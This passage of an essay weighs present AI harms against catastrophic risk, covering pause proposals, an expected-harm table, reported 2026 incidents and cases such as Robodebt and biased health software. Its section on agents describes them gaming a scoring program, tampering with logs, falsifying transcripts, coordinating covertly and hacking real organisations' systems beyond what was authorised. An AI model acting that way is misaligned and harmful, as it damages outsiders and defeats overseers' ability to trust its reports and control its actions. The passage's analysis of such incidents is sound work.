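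Supporters have made very different requests. The pause letter of March 2023 called for a halt only to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It eventually had more than 33,000 signatories, including Bengio and Elon Musk. The extinction statement, which the Center for AI Safety published that May with more than 500 signatories, including Hinton, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority" but did not ask for any particular measure. Richards and colleagues do not object to research on the danger, but they object to that phrase because governments can pass only so many laws and making one danger a priority pushes others down the list.

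Amodei signed the statement but not the letter, and he still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so researchers would have had little to study. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument is awkward for supporters of early action because it means people can prepare too soon.

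In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI responded that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", as quoted in The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

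Amodei went further in September, writing that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, in The Indian Express, reports that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support.

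The governments that would have to act were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. Some readers took the essay for marketing before Anthropic's expected stock market listing. Griffin had made the same charge against the industry's warnings in general in *That terrifying future threat posed by AI?* Asking to slow one's own industry is an odd way to advertise, although a slowdown that applied to every company would also suit whichever was in the lead.

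Supporters disagree about how far to go. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. But he said stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal.

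### A calculation with invented numbers

The usual defence of putting catastrophe first is a calculation of expected harm. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes over the next ten years. The first would prevent half of the 1,000 deaths that faulty hospital software is otherwise certain to cause in that time. The second would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, for example from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. The catastrophe would kill 100 million people.

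The first programme saves 500 lives. The expected number saved by the second is 100 million multiplied by the chance of catastrophe, and then by one tenth. The last column of the table shows the result if the second programme cuts the chance by only a thousandth.

| Chance of the catastrophe | Expected lives saved if the programme cuts the chance by a tenth | Expected lives saved if it cuts the chance by a thousandth |
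|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 500 | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.1 |

In the middle column, the two programmes are equal when the chance of the catastrophe is 1 in 20,000. The government should prepare for the catastrophe if the chance is higher and fix the hospital software if it is lower. With the less effective programme, the two are equal at 1 in 200.

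Nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe precisely enough to know which side of the line it falls on. Whether it was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, people living through the decade would almost certainly see no catastrophe. Yet in the middle column, the catastrophe programme comes out ahead by 20 to 1 if the chance is 1 in 1,000, and the hospital programme comes out ahead by 5 to 1 if it is 1 in 100,000.

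Supporters argue that they don't need an exact probability of catastrophe. With the more effective programme, the government should prepare unless it is more than 99.995 per cent sure that the catastrophe will not happen, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure about a technology that keeps surprising its makers. Häggström calls it "epistemically reckless" to use uncertainty as an excuse for assuming that superhuman AI is decades away or impossible. The strongest part of the case is that uncertainty about a large danger is a reason for some preparation. Häggström still accepts the longtermist argument about future generations, but he now prefers to say that AI might kill us and the people we love within years.

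Richards and colleagues compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the penalty for being wrong is infinite and so outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is. The objection does not apply to the calculation above, where the loss is finite and a small enough chance does favour the hospital. But a milder version is still valid, because anyone who can describe a terrible enough disaster can claim the budget, and critics cannot refute the claim by observation.

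Richards and colleagues also note that governments spend little on deflecting asteroids, even though a large one could end human life. This comparison supports their argument less well, because astronomers can count asteroids and craters and so have evidence that large impacts are rare, while no similar record exists for superhuman AI.

The programme might also do harm. If a slowdown in democracies let a less careful government build the most powerful systems first, it could raise the chance of catastrophe by a tenth, and the figures in the middle column would become expected deaths. Amodei objects to treating the danger as a fixed probability, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. That is a fair point, but someone still has to estimate how much each choice would change the risk, which is as hard as estimating the risk itself.

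The calculation also leaves out the chance to learn from mistakes. A government that chooses the wrong hospital programme can try another the following year, but it may get no second attempt at preventing a catastrophe. This is a good reason to prefer preventing irreversible harm when the estimates for the two options are close, but it does not help much when they differ by a factor of a thousand.

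### What AI agents did in 2026

Until recently, supporters had little evidence beyond arguments and laboratory tests. Then in 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations during tests that were supposed to be closed.

The largest incident was the break-in at Hugging Face in July, while OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangers from advanced AI, investigated it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved between 7 and 13 July, each supposedly in its own separate environment. Within four hours they had developed a way of cheating that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, and tried to tamper with logs.

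noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives more of the findings. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board that nobody had authorised, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Their apparent aim was to find out how the scoring program worked. Investigators also found that 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined were falsified, which is troubling because people rely on transcripts to learn what an agent has done. The investigators worked unpaid and spent six days at OpenAI. According to Amodei, the economic damage was minimal and nobody was hurt.

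OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected, and the earliest incident was in April. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that ran the tests, the test machines were connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were not. The models then attacked real systems as if those systems were part of the exercise.

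Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. In the most serious case, a model took login credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, software that a model had released publicly ran on 15 real computers.

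The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. The second suspected that it was on the real internet but then reasoned that everything was simulated after all. The newest stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Newer models may be better at stopping, but Anthropic warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. Anthropic was also reviewing its own conduct, and at the time of its report it was still discussing an independent review with METR.

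### Human choices and machine behaviour

Critics read these incidents as failures by people. Domino and Weedon, who stress the human decisions behind the Hugging Face break-in, note that the independent investigation treated OpenAI's governance as outside its scope, so the best account of what the agents did includes little about the managers responsible for them. Anthropic's own account fits this reading well. Nobody had properly checked whether the test machines were connected to the internet, nobody was monitoring the logs in real time, and the instructions set no limits on where the models could look. Anthropic concludes that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Kok Tin Gan, who runs a cybersecurity company, told Chan that people who give an AI a goal and let it choose the means should not be surprised when it goes beyond what they intended.

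These facts do not remove the safety concern. If gas escapes because a technician left a valve open, engineers will still ask why one open valve was enough. People will keep making mistakes when they set up tests, so a system that turns a small mistake into an attack on a stranger's computers is dangerous. The OpenAI case is also harder to attribute to settings alone. A badly designed test can explain how the agents got out, but nobody told hundreds of them to coordinate an attack or tamper with logs.

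The two readings call for different remedies. If the main cause was negligence, companies need stricter rules for testing and should pay for the damage they cause. If the cause was something the agents had learned in training, stronger security will only delay the next incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to find out which it was. They would investigate whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address the cause. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months.

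The incidents show that agents can take harmful actions that nobody requested or authorised. This has happened at two leading companies, and in one case large numbers of agents acted together. Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for up to three months. The OpenAI agents apparently attacked another company because doing so might help them with their test, which gives some support to the idea of instrumental goals.

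The incidents do not show that AI could cause human extinction, or that agents want power for its own sake. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Its models were running without the safeguards used in its public products, and it says those safeguards would have blocked the attacks. Because the companies were testing hacking skills, the results are a poor guide to what an agent would do when asked to book a flight.

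Amodei extrapolates from this evidence, reasoning that more capable agents with a similar tendency to misbehave could have caused catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over much of the internet's computing equipment, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face incident "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last. Both claims are forecasts, but unlike the warnings in 2023, they are based on something that happened.

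### How far apart the forecasts are

Forecasts of the worst outcome vary widely. The Indian Express reports that a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, which is close to Evan Hubinger's estimate. Richards and colleagues are closer to Sara Hooker's view and call extinction extremely unlikely, though not impossible. Amodei gives no figure in his November essay but says that the right choices can make the risks "very small". In an August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of its models going off the rails from "very low" to "low", but that rating covers only its own models. These opinions come from people whom journalists quote or who publish essays, so they show the range of views but not where most experts fall within it.

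Many forecasters also disagree about timing. The blogger thezvi argues in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that disagreements about whether to slow down often come from different expectations of how fast AI will advance if nobody intervenes. Two people who agree about everything else could still want to spend this year's budget differently if one expects dangerous systems next year and the other expects them in 2050.

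Even a decade without a catastrophe would be very weak evidence that the warnings had been wrong. Someone might think it equally likely that the chance of catastrophe over the next decade is 10 per cent and that it is zero. If the danger is spread evenly over the ten years, the chance of getting through the first year safely is about 99 per cent even on the higher estimate. One safe year should therefore lower their confidence in the higher estimate only from 50 per cent to about 49.7 per cent, and ten safe years would lower it only to about 47 per cent.

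### What evidence would change minds

Other evidence could count for more than the passing of time. If the investigation METR wants traced the agents' behaviour to a flaw in a single exercise, and the behaviour disappeared once OpenAI corrected the flaw, the case for slowing the whole industry would be weaker. If similar behaviour arose from ordinary training and persisted despite attempts to remove it, the case would be much stronger. Repeated tests of whether models stop when they realise that a target is real would also help show whether the improvement Anthropic saw in its newest model was luck.

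Richards and colleagues have said they would be more worried, and would want governments to act, if machines came to run the whole chain of production from mines to chip factories, or if states built autonomous weapons of mass destruction. It would help if critics who attribute the 2026 incidents to human error were as specific. If they count every incident as human error because people built and ran the system, no incident could persuade them. A fair test would be whether an agent in an ordinary product, with its safeguards on and its settings correct, caused serious harm when nobody had asked for anything of the kind.

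Supporters of preparation face a similar difficulty, because a dangerous system might behave well in tests to deceive people. Good behaviour in tests therefore cannot show that the danger has passed, and supporters need evidence that does not depend on behaviour. Amodei says that avoiding loss of control depends partly on how well developers can look inside a model to see what it is doing. If researchers could reliably find a hidden goal that others had planted in a model without telling them, supporters would have a reason to trust a model in which the same methods found nothing.

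## Two views that reject the choice between present and future

Both cases so far assume a shortage that forces a choice between present and future harms, but some writers reject that choice. Harding and Kirk-Giannini hold that ethics and safety are a single field, so the same people should weigh every harm from AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a technology like electricity or the internet, and that familiar tools can deal with both its everyday harms and its disasters.

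### One field for every harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini count a research project as AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. On this definition, safety research includes both the attempts to shrink the racial gap in waiting times at the hospital clinic and work on whether an AI agent would resist being switched off.

They argue against using "AI safety" only for work on catastrophes from future systems, the narrow sense that left out the hospital scheduler. They also argue against treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in engineered systems, estimates how likely each one is and recommends ways to reduce the risk. People who treat it this way may care a great deal about small harms, but they count a project as safety research only if it uses an engineer's methods.

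A good definition, in their view, should explain why the work everyone already calls AI safety belongs together, and it should help reduce harm. They think the narrow sense does neither. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and the results apply to small harms as much as to large ones. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because it learned from text containing both. The engineering definition has the opposite fault, because it would exclude philosophical work on whether capable machines would seek power, one of the questions that started the field.

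Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the narrow sense of "safety" also distorts research. Suppose two teams run the same experiment on a current model, but only one explains how its result applies to future systems. If safety means preventing future catastrophe, only that team is doing safety research, and the people who bother to give such explanations are mostly those who already believe in the danger. A company could also talk about safety in this sense while resisting rules on the products it sells today. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers on both kinds of harm to publish in the same places and AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

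Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reach a similar position by reviewing the literature. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research in November 2023, followed up the references of 11 influential papers, and kept 383 of the 2,783 papers they found. They sorted the risks into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, the mistakes a system makes when its data are messy or unusual. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes arguments about superintelligence. They conclude that linking AI safety mainly to extinction may exclude researchers who work on safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and make people who doubt the forecasts resist safety measures in general.

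The search method made this result more likely. It excluded nearly all papers that had not been peer reviewed, as well as online forums such as LessWrong, where some communities do much of their thinking about AI safety. The count still shows that there is a large body of work on ordinary faults under the name of safety, whatever people argue about in public.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh describe this work as a natural extension of the engineering that made aircraft and medicines safer. Their description is close to the second habit that Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose, so the people who want a broad field disagree about what unifies it.

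### What a single field would leave out

An obvious objection is that a field covering all harm from AI has no focus. Someone who redesigns a clinic's booking system shares few methods with someone who looks for hidden goals inside a model, and neither could easily judge the other's papers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that the field would still exclude plenty of AI research, including work on power and legitimacy, work that values transparency for its own sake, efforts to win justice for people AI has harmed, and research on how AI could help people flourish.

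This shows that the definition is not empty, but it doesn't tell anyone what to work on. For that, they propose ranking projects by how much each can be expected to reduce harm, with no automatic preference for any kind. Research on catastrophe would keep its place if it had the most merit by this measure, though they suspect it would not. But the ranking depends on the same estimates of catastrophic risk, which nobody can measure, so a grant committee would face the same choice as a government that can afford only one programme, though it might choose better because it would hear from experts on both sides.

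People who work on ethics have more reason to worry about the exclusions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count research on shortening patient B's half-hour wait as safety, but they mostly exclude research on who must answer to her when she asks why she waited, because they see accountability as serving justice first and harm reduction second. Yet in 2023 Gebru and her co-authors chiefly demanded accountability, along with a say for the people affected. If the fields merged under the name of safety, this work could lose its claim on the money and attention that go with the name. Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow a project to belong to more than one field, so ethics need not disappear, but it would then remain a separate field from safety.

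### How far apart the fields are

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, tried to measure how often AI ethics and AI safety researchers take up each other's concerns. They collected 3,555 papers published up to July 2025. Their ethics sample was all 1,775 papers from the field's two main conferences. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they gathered 1,780 papers from an earlier collection and the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

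GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI language model, then scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement, meaning how directly the paper addressed the other field's positions, and on integration, meaning how far it combined the two fields' ideas in one framework. Scores of 3 or 4 counted as high, and the papers were divided into four groups by whether they scored high or low on each measure. The percentages exclude 19 papers whose full text was not online.

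| Group | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 95.4% of the total |
| Coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, including all 172 that the model had at first placed in the three rare groups and 100 chosen at random from the disengaged ones. Their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Where the marks differed, they read the model's reasons and changed their own marks if convinced, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. These later figures are a weaker check than they look, because by then both had seen the model's reasons.

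The count of disengaged papers is more reliable than the smaller counts. Each of the 100 randomly chosen papers represents about 34 others, so if the model had missed just two bridging papers in that sample, it would probably have missed nearly 70 in the whole collection, more than the 59 it found. Even if it had missed several times that many, most papers would still be disengaged.

The 95.4 per cent figure does not measure hostility. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but the marks cannot show whether an omission was deliberate. Someone who writes about image recognition in fog gets a low mark for engagement despite having no particular reason to mention labour rights. Less than 1 per cent of papers openly attacked the other field, and ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to do so.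 Safety papers were more likely to refer to the other field, although most of those references were superficial.

The two fields engaged with each other most directly on value alignment. About a tenth of the disengaged papers dealt with moral reasoning, and about a tenth with reward modelling, which trains a system to predict what people would prefer. Among bridging and confrontational papers, each topic's share was between a quarter and three-eighths. Bridging papers typically applied a method from safety to a question from ethics, such as whose values a system should follow. Confrontational papers expressed doubt that conflicting values could be combined into a single target. No bridging or confrontational paper dealt with making systems robust against attack, which a fifth of the disengaged papers covered.

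Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that people in one community may invoke the other's concerns as cover while keeping their own methods and priorities. The study offers weak evidence of this. Papers in the three rare groups raised discrimination and similar harms more often than disengaged papers did (42 to 50 per cent of them, against 35 per cent), but they were less likely to offer ways of making systems fairer (18 to 25 per cent, against 30 per cent). We would expect this pattern if people were borrowing the vocabulary, but the individual differences were not statistically significant and the groups mix papers from both fields.

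Roytburg and Miller, who found that most collaborations stay within one field, also measured how much the links between the fields depend on a few people. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors that join a safety researcher to an ethics researcher, and found that 88.1 per cent of these chains passed through the best-connected 5 per cent of authors. When they assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was 86.4 per cent, so nearly all of the concentration comes from the usual pattern of scientific collaboration, in which a few people write with many others.

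Their measure of distance needs the same care. Of the pairs with one researcher from each field, 16.9 per cent were connected within five co-authorship steps, against the 21.5 per cent expected if the labels made no difference, so the gap is real. But the share was slightly lower for pairs within ethics, at 15.0 per cent. Ethics seems to be a loose collection of groups, and a merger would have to connect those groups to each other as well as to safety.

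The best reason for the two fields to work more closely is that a remedy in one can cause harm in the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier findings that methods for reducing toxic text can bias a model against marginalised groups. Someone who checks only for toxicity would report an improvement. Catching the problem requires people who know both kinds of test, but it doesn't require a single field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask only for joint work on shared problems, and they think merging the communities may be neither feasible nor desirable.

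### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor want people to see AI as a "normal" technology, whatever happens to the fields that study it. They mean that people can keep control of AI without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs, and that its largest effects will take decades to arrive. They also class electricity as normal, so the word does not mean unimportant.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of a method from the products that companies build with it and from people's use of those products. Narayanan gives an example of each stage in *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation based on the essay. Large language models are a method, a code editor that uses one is a product, and individuals who write simple apps with such tools are early adopters. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of the benefits and harms come with use. A major advance in the laboratory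 may therefore have little effect outside it for years.

They also argue that AI use spreads slowly, and most slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier listed about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Organisations also have to change before they benefit. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned them around production lines.

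Narayanan and Kapoor think that in most work AI will never be much more capable than people who use AI. They think the danger lies in power, meaning the ability to change the world, and that intelligence matters only so far as it leads to power. Those who fear superintelligence expect a sufficiently capable machine to gain power whatever people do, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep it from gaining power, using methods from other kinds of engineering: give a program access only to what its task requires, monitor it, make its actions reversible, and have it stop automatically when something goes beyond a set limit.

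Narayanan and Kapoor think the main defences should also be outside the model. Suppose a criminal asks a chatbot for a persuasive email to a company's staff. The chatbot cannot tell whether the email is marketing or an attempt to steal passwords, because the criminal's plan is not in the request. Email filters, web browser warnings and staff training work against the fraud no matter who wrote the message. They expect such defences to help equally against an AI system that pursues the wrong goal by itself.

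If all this is right, one set of policies covers both kinds of harm. Regulators should concentrate on how people use AI in each sector, as they already do with medical devices and aircraft. Governments should build resilience, the capacity to limit the damage from shocks that nobody foresaw. A hospital that monitored its scheduler, could override it and kept a booking system that worked without it would be better protected against both a biased prediction and an attack.

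Narayanan and Kapoor still call a catastrophe from misaligned AI speculative, in a more precise sense than most critics use. They mean that the true risk may be zero, because research may yet show that the assumptions behind it are false. The asteroid YR4 posed the same type of risk. Astronomers gave it a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but the true chance was either zero or certainty, and more measurements could show which. Like Loi and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations of expected harm for such risks. They also point out that no precise model could supply the probability of catastrophic misalignment.

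### Where the choice comes back

Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is a normal technology, entrenched discrimination, inequality, surveillance and the concentration of power become far more important than the catastrophic risks. This ranking is close to the one that Gebru and others defend, but Narayanan and Kapoor also want defences against catastrophe, and expect most of them to be useful even if no catastrophe occurs.

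Some measures work against each other. Narayanan and Kapoor divide resilience policies into four groups. Three should help whatever AI turns out to be. They include research funding, transparency rules, protection for whistleblowers and support for a free press. The fourth includes the open release of models, which lets anyone download and run them. Open release spreads power and stops a few companies from controlling the market, but it would make a superintelligent system harder to contain. Those who fear such a system favour licences, export controls and bans on open models. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these would leave everyone dependent on a few models with the same weaknesses. They think a compromise is unlikely to work.

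They advise governments to pursue the fourth group cautiously and be ready to change course. That is hard with open models because, as they acknowledge, nobody can control how a model spreads once it is public. If their view of AI is wrong, the models people have already downloaded will stay in circulation. On this question at least, a government does have to choose which prediction about the future to act on.

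They also acknowledge leaving out military AI entirely. They admit that a company whose agents controlled almost every consumer device might do catastrophic damage before the market punished it, and that regulation could come too late if adoption were fast enough. They cite social media as a technology where market forces and regulators both fell short, because harm is so difficult to trace to a product.

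One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples supports them less than they suggest. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs during development was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly been predicting what doctors already knew. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the tool to show why hospitals are slow to adopt complex models, but hospitals did adopt this one. The two also argue that no system will get control of important decisions until it has proved reliable in less critical settings, yet this tool reached patients without doing so.

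### The argument in 2026

Newer adoption figures seem at first to count against the thesis. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), generative AI reached nearly 53 per cent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. The survey's co-chairs say the field is growing faster than the systems around it can adapt.

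Narayanan and Kapoor had answered an earlier version of this point. They noted that 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, and that trying a free chatbot costs far less than buying a computer did. The same reply could apply to the new figures. Stanford HAI reports that 88 per cent of surveyed organisations use AI and 70 per cent use generative AI in at least one business function, but a firm could meet that threshold by letting one department draft emails with it. It also reports that the use of AI agents "remains early". Rapid adoption in decisions about people's health, money or freedom would count against the thesis, but these figures do not measure that.

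Software is a harder case for the thesis. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor judged that AI's effect on real-world software engineering was hard to measure but appeared modest. Amodei's claim that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies suggests a larger effect, although a lot of code is not necessarily a lot of useful software. AI companies are also the first users of their own inventions. They don't need approval from a hospital board or insurer to build the next model with the current one, so the delays that the thesis relies on are shortest at these companies. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might come to improve itself, but answer that adoption would still be slow, which would delay the effect of faster invention on the economy.

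That answer works better for economic effects than for accidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test run by OpenAI, and Hugging Face had not adopted anything. Harm can therefore reach outsiders during development, before the checks that come with adoption begin. The incidents do support Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation of restricted access and monitoring, both of which Anthropic's tests lacked.

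To test their view of human abilities, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion is hard to test fairly. They do not think that getting people to give up a £20 bonus to charity shows much, because people often donate willingly. A system that raised more money than professional fundraisers might therefore not disprove it, and an experiment that persuaded people to seriously harm themselves would be unethical. They concede that both predictions need more precise wording.

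After many people took up the thesis out of disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5, Narayanan and Kapoor warned readers of their website, AI as Normal Technology, against changing their minds because of one product. They describe the thesis as a worldview, and say that opposing worldviews can each look obviously true to the people who hold them. They propose watching how quickly people adopt new AI applications instead, but this would have given no warning of the attack on Hugging Face.

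## What deployed systems have already done

Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the damage from AI to come from its ordinary use, and people who put present harms first say much of it has already happened. Four well-documented cases help test that claim: a debt-recovery scheme in Australia, software that chose patients for extra care in the United States, American arrests that followed face-recognition searches, and sexualised images that users of the social network X made with the chatbot Grok. A court and a public inquiry established what happened in Australia, and researchers with access to a hospital's records did the same for the health software. Much about the arrests and the images is still disputed.

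### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid social security benefits. People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, because the payment fell as earnings rose. The tax office held only a total for the year. Software compared the two records, and when the tax office's total was higher, the government asked the person to explain the difference, often with payslips several years old. If the person didn't give a good answer, the software divided the year's earnings by 26 and used the result as the person's earnings for every fortnight.

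In a simplified example, a shop worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting that she is earning nothing. The full benefit in this example is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above A$100.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | nothing |
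| What averaging assumes she earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none | A$600 |
| Benefit due on the assumed earnings | none claimed | A$150 |
| Supposed overpayment | none | A$450 |

Over the 13 fortnights out of work, the supposed overpayment comes to A$5,850, although she owes nothing. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and people who move in and out of work are among the most likely to claim benefits. The calculation was simple division and involved no machine learning. The scheme was new in issuing huge numbers of debts on this basis without an official first checking with the employer, and in leaving people to prove that they owed nothing.

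In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Some of those affected went without food or took their own lives, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

People who received the letters were complaining publicly by the end of 2016. In 2017 a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal those rulings, but it kept the scheme running. The scheme ended only after a recipient named Deanna Amato sued with the help of a legal aid service. In November 2019 the government conceded her case, and the Federal Court declared that her debt had no legal basis.

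A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. Its head, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law, yet the proposal sent to Cabinet described the scheme as needing no new legislation.

The Australian government settled with Robodebt victims twice. iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims* values the 2020 settlement at A$1.8 billion, but nearly all of that was money the government returned or stopped demanding. Compensation came to about A$112 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The claimants' lawyers appealed in September 2024 because, SBS reports, the first settlement had not taken account of what the Royal Commission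 uncovered. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation.

About 125,000 registered claimants, fewer than a third of the people Murphy counted, will share that money, receiving A$3,800 each on average. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned that anyone who did not register by 6 March 2026 would get none of the money. The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, over three times what the scheme collected.

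### A health programme that measured the wrong thing

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra time with nurses and doctors. Places are expensive and therefore scarce, so software helps choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used product that ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care in the coming year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors were asked to consider anyone above the 55th.

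The software used cost as a proxy for need, which worked badly for Black patients. Their care cost about $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, in part because poorer people have more trouble getting to a doctor. Patients who get less treatment cost less, so the software ranked Black patients as healthier than they were. It did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a hospital that tested its accuracy by comparing predicted and actual costs would have found nothing wrong.

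Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those who qualified automatically, and the researchers calculated that the share would have been 46.5 per cent if equally sick patients had been treated equally.

No one knows how many people this harmed across the country. The study covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at one hospital. Accounts of it often mention 200 million people, but that is an industry estimate of how many Americans such tools are applied to each year. Most of them were never ill enough for a programme, so far fewer patients must have been wrongly passed over.

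The researchers found the problem because they had the scores, the data used to calculate them, and records of what later happened to each patient. Outsiders rarely get all of these. No patient could have exposed the problem, because people do not normally hear about a programme that did not invite them.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. Among patients with the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then worked on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Changing what the software predicted removed most of the bias, much as changing the objective did for the hospital scheduler.

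What happened outside that trial is less clear. Journalists identified the maker as Optum, part of the insurer UnitedHealth, and New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth within days of the study. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted a rule against discrimination by software that supports decisions about care. The rule included a duty to look for tools that use characteristics such as race as inputs. This partly filled the gap in the law that Shanklin and colleagues had pointed out two years earlier, although a search for race among the inputs would have missed this product. The study reports an experiment with the maker, but not that every hospital changed its software or that anyone went back to the patients who had been passed over.

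### Arrests after a face-recognition match

Face-recognition software turns a photograph into a set of measurements and finds the most similar faces in a database. Police can use it to search for a suspect caught on camera. The search can return several people who look like the suspect even when the suspect is not in the database, so most or all of them may have nothing to do with the crime.

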